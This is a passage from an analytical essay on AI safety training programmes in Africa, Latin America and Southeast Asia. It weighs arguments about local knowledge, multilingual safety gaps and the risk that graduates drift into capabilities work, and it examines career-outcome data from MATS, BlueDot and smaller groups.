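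Supporters reply that somebody has to make the labs' own models safe. Outside researchers often cannot see how a lab trains its models, and they cannot change the training. A safety researcher inside the lab can find a fault and persuade colleagues to fix it, while an outsider's report is less likely to lead to a fix. MATS staff similarly argue for more safety work at Anthropic because they want to reduce the extra cost of making each new model safe, so that companies have less reason to skip that work.

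The results at the labs do not settle the matter either. If a company releases a powerful model and nothing terrible happens, its safety team may have prevented a disaster, or there may have been none to prevent. Ngo told a researcher who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams that a lab cannot reliably know how close its models are to taking control, and can go on believing its plan works until the models take control. A programme can at least report lab safety jobs separately, so that donors who disagree about them can draw their own conclusions.

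### What has to be true

The critics are right about safety programmes only if the training causes many trainees to end up in capabilities work. Araujo's stories show only that some trainees end up there, and a few of those might have joined a lab without any safety programme.

The trainees must also make a difference to the labs that hire them. Suppose a programme sends ten people into capabilities jobs, and each gets 5 per cent more done than the person the lab would otherwise have hired. Together the ten add half a worker, assuming the rejected candidates do not go to a rival lab. Supporters who rely on this argument have to apply the same discount to safety jobs. Whether the programme then does harm on balance depends on the break-even ratio.

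Araujo's worry about governments could come true even if no trainee joins a lab. But talk of catching up would have to lead a government to spend money it would otherwise have kept, and the spending would have to make the frontier labs work faster, which spending on crop-disease software would not.

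## Whether a wider talent base changes which risks get attention

In both the multiplier argument and the break-even ratio, safety workers are treated as roughly interchangeable. Some supporters think this misses the main reason to train people in lower-income countries, which is that they will work on dangers few people in San Francisco or London have noticed.

### The argument from local knowledge

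Researchers choose problems based partly on what they know. Most people who work on AI safety live in a few rich cities, so they are likely to overlook harms that are easy to see in Kano or Manila. If so, recruiting researchers in those places should bring these harms to the field's attention, even if the recruits are no more able than current researchers.

An AI safety organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, argued in 2026 that the field almost ignores Africa's 1.4 billion people, since its main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley and its conferences take place in San Francisco and London. The organiser builds language software for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and finds that what models learn from Western text about mental distress or acceptable behaviour is often wrong for West Africa. The organiser also worries that governments with weak regulators will adopt AI and gradually lose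 the ability to oversee it.

The organiser estimated that at most about ten people were doing AI safety work in Africa. That estimate is probably too low unless it covers only work on catastrophic risk, and the organiser later agreed that more work was under way than outsiders could see.

People who make this argument define safety differently. At Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), an online panel with speakers from five regions, the moderator Chinasa Okolo said that accounts of AI safety "often prioritize Western perspectives and technical risk". Maia Levy Daniel, speaking about Latin America, said the term has no perfect translation in Spanish. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted it to cover cultural sensitivity, control over local data, economic resilience and the environment. Under a definition that broad, almost any AI research in Trinidad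 could count as safety work, so training there would trivially widen the field. Grace Chege of ILINA defined safety more narrowly, as research and action to prevent societal harm from frontier AI, including present risks that could grow. The claim that training widens the field is more interesting under her definition, because it could be false.

### Does background change what people study?

The best evidence on whether background shapes choice of topic comes from science and business in general. Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, analysed 5.4 million articles published between 2008 and 2019 by 1.6 million lead authors in the United States. They inferred each author's probable gender and race from names and census records. They then used a computer model to sort articles in health and the social sciences into several hundred topics, based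 on which words tended to appear together.

Few names or articles fit a single category, so the team counted in fractions. Suppose a woman's family name implies a 70 per cent probability that she is Black, and 80 per cent of her article concerns maternal health. The article then adds 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, to the number of Black women writing on maternal health. Adding up these fractions shows which groups are over-represented in which topics, although nobody knows the race of any individual author.

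The differences were large and mostly unsurprising. Black authors wrote more than their share of the articles on racial discrimination and African studies, Latino authors on immigration and learning a second language, and women on gender-based violence and pregnancy. White authors were spread most evenly across topics. Kozlowski and colleagues estimated that if American researchers had matched the 2010 population, over 40 years they would have written 29 per cent more articles on public health, 26 per cent more on gender-based violence and 18 per cent more on mental health.

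Kozlowski and colleagues call that estimate coarse. It depends on newcomers choosing topics similar to those chosen by earlier members of their group, but some early researchers may have studied discrimination because other subjects were closed to them. The study also covers only the United States, and its detailed topics come from health, the social sciences and the humanities. A Kenyan lawyer who studies AI regulation may well choose different problems from a Californian lawyer in the same field. There is less reason to expect such a difference between a Kenyan and a Californian who study the internal calculations of the same language model.

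Companies show a similar pattern. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2023), in *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, matched the founders of American start-ups with data on who used their phone apps. Women accounted for 54 per cent of the time spent on these apps. Their share was 9 percentage points higher for apps with all-female founding teams than for apps with all-male ones, and the gap was almost as wide within a single category of app. An app's home state also had a share of its use about 8.6 percentage points larger than other states' shares, compared with an average of about 2 per cent per state. Founders may find their first customers nearby, so the geographic gap doesn't prove that they design for people like their neighbours.

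Data from Finland come closer to showing cause and effect. *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025), by the same economists, uses chance differences in the backgrounds of people's fellow students. Entrepreneurs who had studied alongside more people from poorer families were more likely to start a firm selling necessities, such as food, and did not earn more or less as a result. This supports the idea that what people see around them affects what they work on. It also suggests that contact with people from other backgrounds can achieve some of what recruiting them would. A London researcher who spends a year among colleagues in Nairobi may come home with new questions. But a Kenyan researcher who spends ten years in Berkeley may end up working on the same questions as colleagues there.

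A small programme could considerably change which risks get attention if its trainees chose different subjects from existing researchers. In a field of 1,000 researchers, for example, only ten might study how AI systems behave in African languages. If a programme added 20 African researchers and half of them took up that subject, it would double the number of people studying it while enlarging the field by only 2 per cent.

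Donors could also pay existing researchers to switch subjects. Einiö and colleagues mention a study of medical patents by Koning and colleagues, in which the link between female inventors and women's health weakened over time. Koning and colleagues thought this might be because funders had begun to promote research on women's health, which drew in men too. But funders must first learn that a subject is neglected, and a recruit may be the person who tells them.

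### Whether anyone takes up the work

A new researcher can also notice something important and be ignored. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, examined the records of about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They used software to pick out the main concepts in each thesis and looked for pairs that no earlier thesis had linked. Lilian Bruch's thesis, for example, was the first to connect HIV with monkeys. They counted how often later work used each new pair.

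The average thesis introduced nine new links, and about half of all new links were never used again. Women and non-white students introduced more new links than men and white students, but other scholars took up their links less often. For women, this was partly because they connected ideas from more distant fields, which specialists are slower to adopt. A later study, *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, similarly found that the topics attracting the most diverse teams were not the most cited.

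By contrast, *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science*, from the National Association of Scholars, a US advocacy group, argued that the thesis data may show "just the opposite" of a benefit from diversity. A new link between terms may go unused because it was not worth using, and counting new pairs of terms cannot distinguish a discovery from an odd combination. Hofstra and colleagues themselves say that novelty is not automatically innovation.

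Their findings on careers are harder to explain in this way, because they compare students whose links other scholars took up equally often. At typical levels of uptake, students whose gender was in the minority in their discipline were about 4 per cent less likely than the majority to become research professors, and at very high levels the gap was 15 per cent. If AI safety works like the rest of science, a graduate in Kampala who identifies a neglected risk will need a mentor or employer willing to act on an unfamiliar idea. A programme that teaches her to spot the risk but doesn't help her find that support may change very little.

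### What trainees choose

The research at the Deep Learning Indaba shows what people trained in general AI work on when they choose for themselves. The Indaba accepted 19 of more than 90 submissions for its 2025 proceedings. A substantial share of the accepted papers dealt with African languages, including translation, speech recognition and tests of language models. Others looked for bias in systems used in health and education. The rest covered subjects such as farming, climate, wildlife conservation and robotics.

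Local knowledge affects these choices, but it leads to useful products more often than to work on risk. The tests for bias can count as safety work, but a wildlife monitoring system does not, however valuable it is. The language papers are harder to classify. Hussen and colleagues examined 20 models and found that they supported only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Closing that gap would make AI more useful to Africans, but it would also bring in new users whose languages the safety tests may not cover.

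Bailur, Natabaalo and Migwe estimated in *AI, Livelihoods, and Building Futures* that about 80 per cent of the Indaba's 277 research posters had a technical focus. They had brought seven female doctoral students, most of whom found this focus overwhelming because they approached AI from the social sciences. One of them, Rashidat Ibrahim, who studies AI ethics in Nigerian universities, remembered thinking "what am I doing here?" on the first day. By the end she had decided that the technology world needed her. A gathering can therefore bring more regions into AI research while leaving out many of the people best placed to study AI's effects on work or education.

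Safety programmes draw more projects about harm. AI Safety Diliman, a group in the Philippines, presented the work of its first governance cohort in Quezon City in May 2026. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), researchers on one project held workshops with staff in the outsourcing industry, one of the country's largest, to learn how AI was changing their targets and how closely their employers monitored them. Another project examined how countries that use frontier AI but do not build it can turn safety principles into enforceable law. A third tested whether language models' answers favoured one side in the impeachment of Sara Duterte, and whether the answers changed with the wording or language of the question.

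A researcher in London could have thought of any of these, but probably wouldn't have chosen the outsourcing workers and would have struggled to recruit them. The cohort's backers include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), so some money from people worried about catastrophe already goes to a programme with a broader range of subjects.

Trainees' choices also depend on what organisers offer. ILINA's *JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven subjects that ILINA particularly wants fellows to study. Three are explicitly about Africa or poorer countries: African AI policy, how European AI law influences those countries, and how frontier AI could cause harm there. The other four are whistleblower protection, tests for misuse, AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, and legal responsibility for harm. A fellowship in Oxford could list the same four. If several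 fellows choose AI agents, the list might explain their choice just as well as their own interests do.

### Do courses import an agenda?

A course meant to widen the range of risks that get attention could narrow it instead. Students arrive with questions from their own countries, spend months reading about American labs, and learn that the field rewards work on those labs' concerns.

ILINA's teaching material gives this worry some support. In the *Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* for the programme's fourth edition, Cecil Abungu writes that the course has no particular national focus but will "most frequently refer to the US and the EU". After two introductory weeks, its governance classes cover catastrophic risk, company safety policies, audits, standards of evidence, computing power, access to information and legal liability. The required reading on catastrophic risk includes a paper by Ngo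 and colleagues on how a trained system could come to pursue harmful goals, and a discussion paper from the British government's AI Safety Summit. An article Abungu co-wrote on why poorer countries should care about advanced AI is only suggested reading. In the liability class, students read about a Canadian airline's chatbot.

This choice of material makes sense because the companies whose models may pose the greatest risk are mostly in the United States, and the European Union has the most comprehensive AI law. A Kenyan official who wants to influence the companies or the law needs to know how they work. Abungu also tells students to form their own opinions, includes a discussion of whether people overstate the risks, and devotes a class to finding a good research question. The African and other subjects listed for the following edition show that the programme did not expect its fellows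 to keep to the syllabus.

ILINA could measure how its seminar changes participants' priorities by asking them, when they apply and again when the seminar ends, which three risks they would most like to study. If the answers given in Nairobi and Accra became more like those given in Berkeley, the seminar would be importing an agenda. This would not necessarily be a failure, because some participants may have learned that a risk they had never heard of is more serious than the one they had in mind.

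Two of the arguments for training are in tension. The multiplier argument is based on the assumption that safety researchers already know roughly what needs doing but are short of people, so a good course teaches the existing agenda, while the argument from local knowledge is based on the assumption that this agenda has gaps. A programme can serve both aims to some extent, as ILINA does by teaching a common syllabus and then letting fellows choose. But the weeks a programme spends on European law leave less time for African institutions, and a graduate who specialises in a neglected subject may find it harder to get hired by a safety organisation in London.

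### Safety in other languages

Safety in languages other than English is the clearest example of a gap that recruits from lower-income countries could help to close. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful advice, but they do much of this training and testing in English. The resulting safeguards work less well in some other languages, particularly those with little digital text. Researchers call these low-resource languages, though some have tens of millions of speakers.

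Hausa is widely spoken in northern Nigeria and Niger. Inuwa-Dutse, whose work appears in a recent review, tested a language model in Hausa and found that it described toxic local products as safe. An engineer in California would be unlikely to run that test, because it requires knowing the language and what people in Kano buy. Someone who believed the model could be poisoned, even if the model had passed every safety test in English.

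*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety from 2020 to 2024. They came from the main conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the leading society for research on language and computing. The review found a large and growing gap in coverage between English and other languages. Researchers rarely studied a non-English language on its own, and those who worked on English often did not clearly state which language they had used.

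Yong and colleagues also found that even languages with plenty of digital text received very little attention. This complicates the argument for recruiting in poorer countries, because many speakers of French, German and Japanese already work in AI research and their languages are still largely unstudied. Researchers may prefer English because its datasets already exist, or because they expect reviewers to find the results more interesting. A Yoruba speaker who joins the field will face the same incentives. The survey classified papers by language and did not record where their authors lived, so it cannot show whether a more international group of researchers would have chosen differently.

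The pattern has lasted since then. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety work across languages as underdeveloped and attributes this to heavy reliance on English-centred data. For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues searched about 1,500 papers and found 50 that met their criteria. They name three sets of safety tests for African languages and at least seven for South and Southeast Asia. Their search covered only studies written in English, so it may have missed local work.

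The review offers some evidence about who does this research. Seven of its 12 authors list an African affiliation. Four of them, including the first three named, are at the Cameroon centre of AIMS, the network that launched the AMMI master's degree. Others are at Bayero University Kano in Nigeria and the University of Pretoria in South Africa. Several contributors to a safety survey therefore came from a network known mainly for general training in mathematics and AI. One review cannot show how often this happens, but it is an example of the first step in the argument, that people study a problem they are well placed to see.

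Some of the people who do this work live outside Africa. Tassallah Abdullahi, another of the review's authors, is at Brown University in the United States. Abdullahi was the lead author of UbuntuGuard, which Lemofouet and colleagues call the first African safety benchmark based on policy. (A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models.) Universities in rich countries can contribute, provided they employ people who know the languages or work closely with those who do.

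### How much depends on local researchers

The studies in the review suggest that translating English safety tests often fails when the harm depends on culture, so the field may need researchers from countries such as Nigeria or Indonesia as well as translators. An insult can become harmless when translated, and a list of dangers written for Americans will not include a toxic product sold only in Hausa-speaking markets.

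CultureGuard, a project by Joshi and colleagues, shows how people with local knowledge can help. The team used language models to generate examples of safe and unsafe text suited to each culture. A separate program filtered out poor examples, and native speakers checked the results. The team used about 386,000 examples in nine languages to train a "guard" model, which monitors another model's conversations for harmful content. On tests in languages other than English, this model did better than guards trained on translated English data.

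In Singapore, Tan and colleagues built a content filter that accounts for local kinds of harm and for Singlish, a local form of English that borrows from other languages. It beat commercial filters, and adding crudely translated training data made it worse. This is good evidence that local knowledge matters, but Singapore is a rich country, and people trained in poorer countries may not have the money or the jobs to build similar filters.

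Other results favour general methods. Bell and colleagues found that, for most low-resource languages, translating text into English and then checking it for abuse worked better than using a filter trained on many languages. Bu and colleagues tried to spread safety training from one language to the rest. A language model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, which defines a direction. The team trained the model to match the directions for the same sentence in different languages, so that it would treat a dangerous request alike in all of them. The method needed no example answers in the new languages.

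If methods like this succeed, a few engineers at a frontier lab could extend a known safeguard to dozens of languages without hiring speakers of each. Lemofouet and colleagues warn that few of these techniques have been tested much in African languages, and that they may achieve little where the model has barely learned the language. Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful in Hausa and check whether the safeguard worked. Local researchers therefore seem most valuable for finding harms and designing tests, and less necessary for extending a safeguard against a danger everyone already recognises.

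### Local harms and catastrophic risks

Many people in AI safety worry most about catastrophic risks. To them, a fellowship that leads to research on outsourcing jobs in Manila may have spent scarce money on the wrong problem. The organiser in Ibadan often hears a polite version of this objection when people wonder whether AI safety work in Nigeria is really AI safety.

How much such a project sets back the effort to prevent catastrophes depends on what would have happened without it. The field loses a researcher if the trainee would otherwise have studied how to keep advanced AI under control, but only the money for her place and some of her mentor's time if she would have gone into banking. The loss is greater if her place would otherwise have gone to an applicant who wanted to work on a catastrophic risk. Programmes that turn away many good candidates, such as the one in Cape Town, should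 therefore take the objection more seriously than new groups struggling to fill their places.

Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania on the Brookings panel, made the opposite complaint. He accused the AI safety movement of neglecting present harms while "chasing undefined futures", and pointed to data centres that use water and power in a region already threatened by rising seas. Like the worried donor, he sees the two kinds of work as competing for money, but he thinks it should go to addressing present harms.

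Others reply that the same research can often serve both purposes. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave the Brookings audience the example of organised cybercrime. Scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people and cost Americans billions of dollars a year. More capable AI could help these networks write convincing messages, imitate voices and break into computers. Kraprayoon wants the people who test frontier models to work with experts from the region, who know how the criminals operate and which tools they would probably adopt. This would help protect Southeast Asians now and improve estimates of how much damage a more powerful model could do.

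The language gap also overlaps with catastrophic risk. People in many countries can use a frontier model, so a safeguard against helping someone build a weapon has to work in every language the model understands. A researcher who starts by looking for bad medical advice in Hausa may find a weakness that also matters for much worse dangers. One of ILINA's research areas covers this overlap, and fellows there are asked to look for threats to poorer countries that would not exist without frontier AI.

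The reply is strong for cybercrime and language but weak for some other subjects trainees choose. Better conditions for outsourcing workers would benefit them but do little to stop a powerful AI system from escaping human control. Donors who care only about catastrophe have reason to fund some local subjects and leave others to funders with broader aims, though donors who also care about ordinary harms have less need to choose between subjects.

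Researchers in poorer countries may also lack the means to study the risks they notice. Chege told the panel that frontier companies decide which parts of their models to share and with whom, and that African researchers are short of computing power, reliable electricity and funding. A fellow in Nairobi can test a public chatbot in Swahili from a laptop but, like most researchers outside the labs, she usually cannot see why its safeguards failed or fix them.

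## Where graduates of safety courses go

Safety programmes in lower-income countries publish little about their graduates' careers. Most are only a few years old, and their organisers collect nearly all the data on outcomes, usually by asking participants. The programmes mostly report early steps, such as finishing a course or applying for a fellowship, and can identify only a few graduates with safety jobs.

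### Results in lower-income countries

Condor Camp reported that eight of the 24 students at its November 2024 camp in South Africa applied for entry-level places, including Anthropic's fellowship. All eight passed the first screening, and two reached later stages. Six participants started AI safety groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. Two worked on model evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town.

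Students also said, before and after the camp, what might keep them out of the field. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from fifteen to eight, but the number worried about funding rose from five to ten. They may have learned how few paid posts there are, in which case the camp left them better informed but no more likely to get a job.

Leo Hyams, who founded AI Safety South Africa, reports helping at least ten people decide to move into AI safety. They include a software engineer at BlueDot, a MATS fellow and people who have published papers at two large AI conferences. The organisation has also run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. If all ten people came from those courses, about one participant in 20 made the move, which is close to the 4 per cent of Brazilian alumni whom Condor Camp counts in safety positions. However, helping with a career decision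 can mean a year of mentoring or one useful conversation, so the organisation may have influenced some of the ten much more than others.

The same organisation runs the Cape Town fellowship on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems behave towards one another and towards people. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the organisers accepted about one applicant in 100, and the first ten fellows finished in April 2026. Two fellows built a tool to test whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a debate. Another designed a test of how well agents decide when to share private information. It is too early to know much about the fellows' careers.

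The ten fellows came from eight countries. Between four and six were from South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil, and the rest were from China, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Even if all ten take safety jobs, the fellowship will have added at most six people from lower-income countries to the field. Organisers who choose one applicant in 100 will pick people with good prospects elsewhere.

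In Manila, ten of the 13 people in WhiteBox Research's first cohort reached the research phase in 2024. Four of them came third in a hackathon (a short research contest) with a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions, and a fifth was on the winning team at another. Apart Research, which organised both contests, invited all five to do further research. The average participant began the course neutral about a career in AI safety and finished its training phase with the field among their top three career plans. WhiteBox's founders then estimated a 75 per cent chance that at least one fellow would win a research place, job or grant because of the course by the end of 2024. A second cohort went ahead with a $93,200 grant. In the final report on Manifund, co-founder Brian Tan accounts for the spending and refers donors to a separate retrospective for the first cohort's results.

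Carreras con Impacto, which trains Latin American students to work on catastrophic risks, shows how few people who start a first course may go on to do research. It received 1,449 applications and accepted 351 people, of whom about 236 finished. They proposed 62 projects, and the organisers chose ten for 14 weeks of mentoring. Only three of the ten concerned AI. One reproduced a method for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts people can interpret, another examined an American scheme for sharing computing power, and the third dealt with biometric data. Two of the three students later co-founded a safety group in Colombia.

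Carreras con Impacto also asked its mentored students what would have happened without the programme. It reported that 63.6 per cent would not have learned about catastrophic risks or how to choose between causes, and that 72.7 per cent would not have done their project. These percentages are consistent with seven and eight people out of 11, so one different answer would change either figure by about nine percentage points. Neither figure measures whether students went on to work in the field.

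ML4Good runs ten-day bootcamps in Colombia, Brazil and elsewhere. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says ML4Good reaches 250 students a year. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gergő Gaspar that the founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, but found bootcamps the most cost-effective way to get people to commit full time. ML4Good published an assessment of its results in 2026, including a response rate and a cost per outcome, but does not seem to have published separate results for Latin America.

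Doing well at a short event can show ability and stamina and may get someone noticed, but it is several steps away from a career. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* reports that 33 people arrived on a Friday in 2026 and 12 stayed until 5 a.m. on the last day to finish their work. The hub won four of the 13 awards and honourable mentions, from 216 entries worldwide. One winning project was a dataset of drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia, a subject a team in London probably would not have thought of.

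Other programmes have even fewer results to show so far. allAfrica's *Nigeria* reports that 55 people graduated from a pan-African governance fellowship. The fellowship's project lead, Abba Muhammad Gadanya, expects to judge it by later "decisions taken in ministries, agencies, universities, and regulatory institutions". There also seems to be no public count of where ILINA's fellows go. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes a scheme that places scientists and engineers from around the world with safety organisations for three to six months, after which the host may keep them on. This scheme could produce clearer evidence because job offers from hosts would be easy to count, but no results appear to be public.

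| Programme | People trained | What the organisers reported | When they measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, South Africa | 24 | 8 applied for entry-level places; 2 reached later stages | after the November 2024 camp |
| AI Safety South Africa | more than 200 on two courses | at least 10 people helped to change career | by 2025 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation fellowship, Cape Town | 10 | research posters and prototypes | at the end, in 2026 |
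| WhiteBox Research, Manila | 13 | 10 reached the research phase; 5 invited to do more research | during the 2024 course |
| Carreras con Impacto, Latin America | 351 on courses; 10 mentored projects | about 7 of 11 mentored students new to the subject; 2 co-founded a safety group | after the mentoring, in 2024 |
| Bogotá hackathon hub | 33 | 4 of 13 awards and mentions | at the end, in 2026 |

### When the result is another course

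Many of these results are steps towards more training. Condor Camp reports applications to fellowships, WhiteBox aimed to get its fellows into other programmes, and one of Carreras con Impacto's future founders won a place at an ML4Good bootcamp. This makes sense for beginners, who need more than one short course before anyone will hire them, but it lets several programmes claim the same person as a success. If a student in Johannesburg goes to a Condor Camp, takes a course with AI Safety South Africa and ends up at MATS, a donor who adds up the three programmes' reports could count one new researcher three times.

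Even advanced fellowships share many participants. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS and Pivotal. About 21 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. Only 12 per cent had done one before, and 11 per cent had done one afterwards. The share who went on to another was 7 per cent at MATS and 20 per cent at ERA, a programme in Cambridge. Clay thought doing another fellowship afterwards was inefficient, but a commenter replied that some people need six months to change career and others need three.

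### BlueDot's 2022 course

Larger international courses have better records. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* tracked the 342 people, out of 450 applicants, who were offered a place on a course about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. BlueDot staff judged from CVs and application forms that 18 of them already worked in AI safety. In early 2024 staff searched for each person online, surveyed the alumni, and found 123 working on safety more or less full time, a rise from 5 to 36 per cent in about two years.

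BlueDot looked up everyone, so the count did not depend on who answered the survey, but staff had to judge from public profiles whether a job was safety work. BlueDot also had poor attendance records for 2022 and could not tell who had done the reading, so some of the 123 may have taken little of the course.

The number of people working in AI safety rose by 105, but 85 of them had written on their applications that they wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had intended to do something else or had no plans. After comparing those plans with the survey replies, BlueDot concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. The course therefore seems to have changed the career direction of up to 20 people, or about 6 per cent of those offered a place.

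That figure could be too low, because many people who plan to change careers never do, and the course may have helped some of the 85 follow through. It could also be too high. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and some people with no earlier interest in AI safety would have moved into it over the next year even without the course.

The 108 applicants whom BlueDot turned down could help show how many people the course moved into safety work. If 27 of them (25 per cent) were now working in safety, the accepted group would be only 11 percentage points ahead. That gap would amount to about 38 people, and the course would account for fewer of them if BlueDot had picked the stronger candidates. BlueDot has not published what happened to the applicants it rejected.

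The 80,000 Hours guide assumed that BlueDot's courses had made people who now work in the field about 10 per cent more likely to join it. The figure for the 2022 cohort was 16 per cent (20 of the 123), so the assumption looks reasonable if BlueDot judged its own course fairly. Condor Camp's 4 per cent in Brazil looks less poor beside BlueDot's 36 per cent given that Condor Camp recruits students who are new to AI safety, whereas many of BlueDot's were already on their way into the field.

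BlueDot says the course also helped the other 85 find useful roles sooner. If it saved each of them six months, it added about 42 years of safety work. Twenty extra people who each stayed for ten years would add 200 years, nearly five times as much. But if AI will overtake human researchers in three years, those 20 people could add at most 60 years of useful work, and helping committed people start sooner is worth nearly as much as finding new ones.

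### How many go into capabilities work

The table does not show how many graduates work on capabilities. WhiteBox says it will not support anyone who wants a capabilities job at a top lab, but it cannot stop a former fellow from taking one. The available figures on this come from the large fellowships based mainly in Berkeley and Britain.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of the respondents, 49 per cent had a job or internship in AI safety research, and 29 per cent were doing such research independently. One person (1.4 per cent) said they worked on capabilities.

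MATS originally published this figure as 7 per cent, based on five people. It then removed two who had not finished the programme in the period covered and two who replied late. Including the two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4 per cent, but MATS considers that misleading because it also left out other late replies. An earlier MATS report put the share at 3.7 per cent and mentioned an alumnus who had joined a lab's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

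The ratio mentioned earlier, of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, comes from MATS's later career data. The 2024 survey had implied a ratio of 56 to one, or about 19 to one with the two late replies. Alumni may have moved into capabilities work over time, or later cohorts may have been more drawn to it. The roughly 85 alumni who did not reply to the survey could also explain most of the difference. If ten of them had been working on capabilities and 45 on safety, the ratio for everyone would have been about nine to one.

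Clay estimated that around 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay used AI tools to gather the data, decided quickly who counted as working in safety, and described the results as a rough guide. The 647 include people who were still on a fellowship, and several of the nine programmes prepare people for policy or journalism, which rarely lead to building models. The share among technical researchers is therefore probably higher. If all 30 had been at MATS, they would make up 14 per cent of the 218 MATS fellows in the dataset.

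These figures make it unlikely that anywhere near half of all fellows end up in capabilities work. The 1.4 per cent figure is too low to rely on, and a share of between 4 and 14 per cent fits the rest of the evidence. But the 14 per cent excludes safety staff at frontier labs, whom some critics would include.

### Who replies, and what they can know

People who are doing well in a field have more reason to answer its surveys. Someone who left for a job in banking may ignore the email or feel awkward about replying. MATS acknowledges this bias in its 2025 survey, which 123 alumni chose to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Nathan Labenz puts the number of alumni at about 446 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, so perhaps three in ten replied.

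Organisers can get more survey replies by making them a condition of payment. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes an anonymous survey that every graduate completed, because each had to confirm completing it before receiving a stipend. This works at the end of a course, but organisers who ask about jobs two years later have no stipend left to withhold. They can instead look graduates up, as BlueDot did.

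Even if all alumni replied, they could only guess what they would have done without the training. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of MATS respondents said their published research "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two very different answers, since anyone who is merely unsure can choose "possibly". Thirty per cent said they would have attended without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into AI safety, although their willingness to attend unpaid doesn't show that they could have done so.

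Some individual comments are more informative than the percentages. One former fellow said that without MATS they probably would not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70 per cent sure the change was for the better. Another had applied for suitable safety jobs for years and found it "too stressful" to live on short-term grants. Both might count as successes in a tally of people doing safety work. The 29 per cent doing independent research could include people with secure funding and others who would soon have to leave.

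The 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Many alumni therefore valued MATS partly for making them easier to hire. This helps graduates, and employers with many applications to sort through, but the field may gain little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, so employers should have plenty of junior researchers to choose from.

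### Comparing graduates with people who just missed a place

An evaluation specialist who checked 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026, including MATS and BlueDot, found that none had published results for a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. None of the 17 is based in a lower-income country, and some have budgets in the tens of millions of dollars. The small groups in Manila and Cape Town are no worse at evaluating their results than these richer programmes.

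Of the 17, an outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, a research programme that has run since 2018, came closest. Arb Research looked up 101 people from three past camps and compared their safety research before and after. It then judged whether each person who had begun to do more would have succeeded without the camp. It tentatively concluded that creating researchers this way did slightly more good than funding a typical safety project, but warned that this depended heavily on one's views about AI safety. Arb was less biased than the camp's own staff would have been, but it was still guessing what each person would have done without the camp.

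Programmes could replace much of the guesswork by comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, as suggested earlier for the Indaba. They already have the application scores they need to do this. The two groups should be almost equally able, so if those admitted are much more likely to be in safety work two years later, the fellowship is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity and have used it to study research grants and support for start-ups.

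The method works best when selection is imprecise, which it seems to be. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that, in three cohorts, application information explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. So an applicant who narrowly missed a place could easily have done as well as one who narrowly got in.

Kidd, who directs MATS, has objected to a stricter test, assigning places at random among a programme's best applicants. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the most important results can take 18 months to appear. Kidd also thinks the field should not accept weaker cohorts when powerful AI may be only a few years away. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they do not apply to looking up past applicants, which would not affect who gets a place. Programmes would need a legal basis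 for using old applications this way, and could ask new applicants for consent on the application form.

Small cohorts are a bigger obstacle, especially in lower-income countries. Suppose six of the ten Cape Town fellows get safety jobs, compared with four of the ten rejected applicants who came closest to getting in. If the fellowship had no effect and everyone had a 50 per cent chance of getting a safety job, a gap of at least two people in either direction would appear about half the time. To reliably detect a difference between 60 and 40 per cent, the organisers would need nearly 100 people in each group, so they would have to combine many cohorts or share data with other programmes.

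A comparison near the cut-off would also provide little evidence about the best fellows. Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good said the bootcamps are mostly for the top three participants out of 15, who often go on to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants would miss whatever the course did for those three. But outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The comparison would be more useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for extra places than to one deciding whether the course should exist.

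### No breakdown by country

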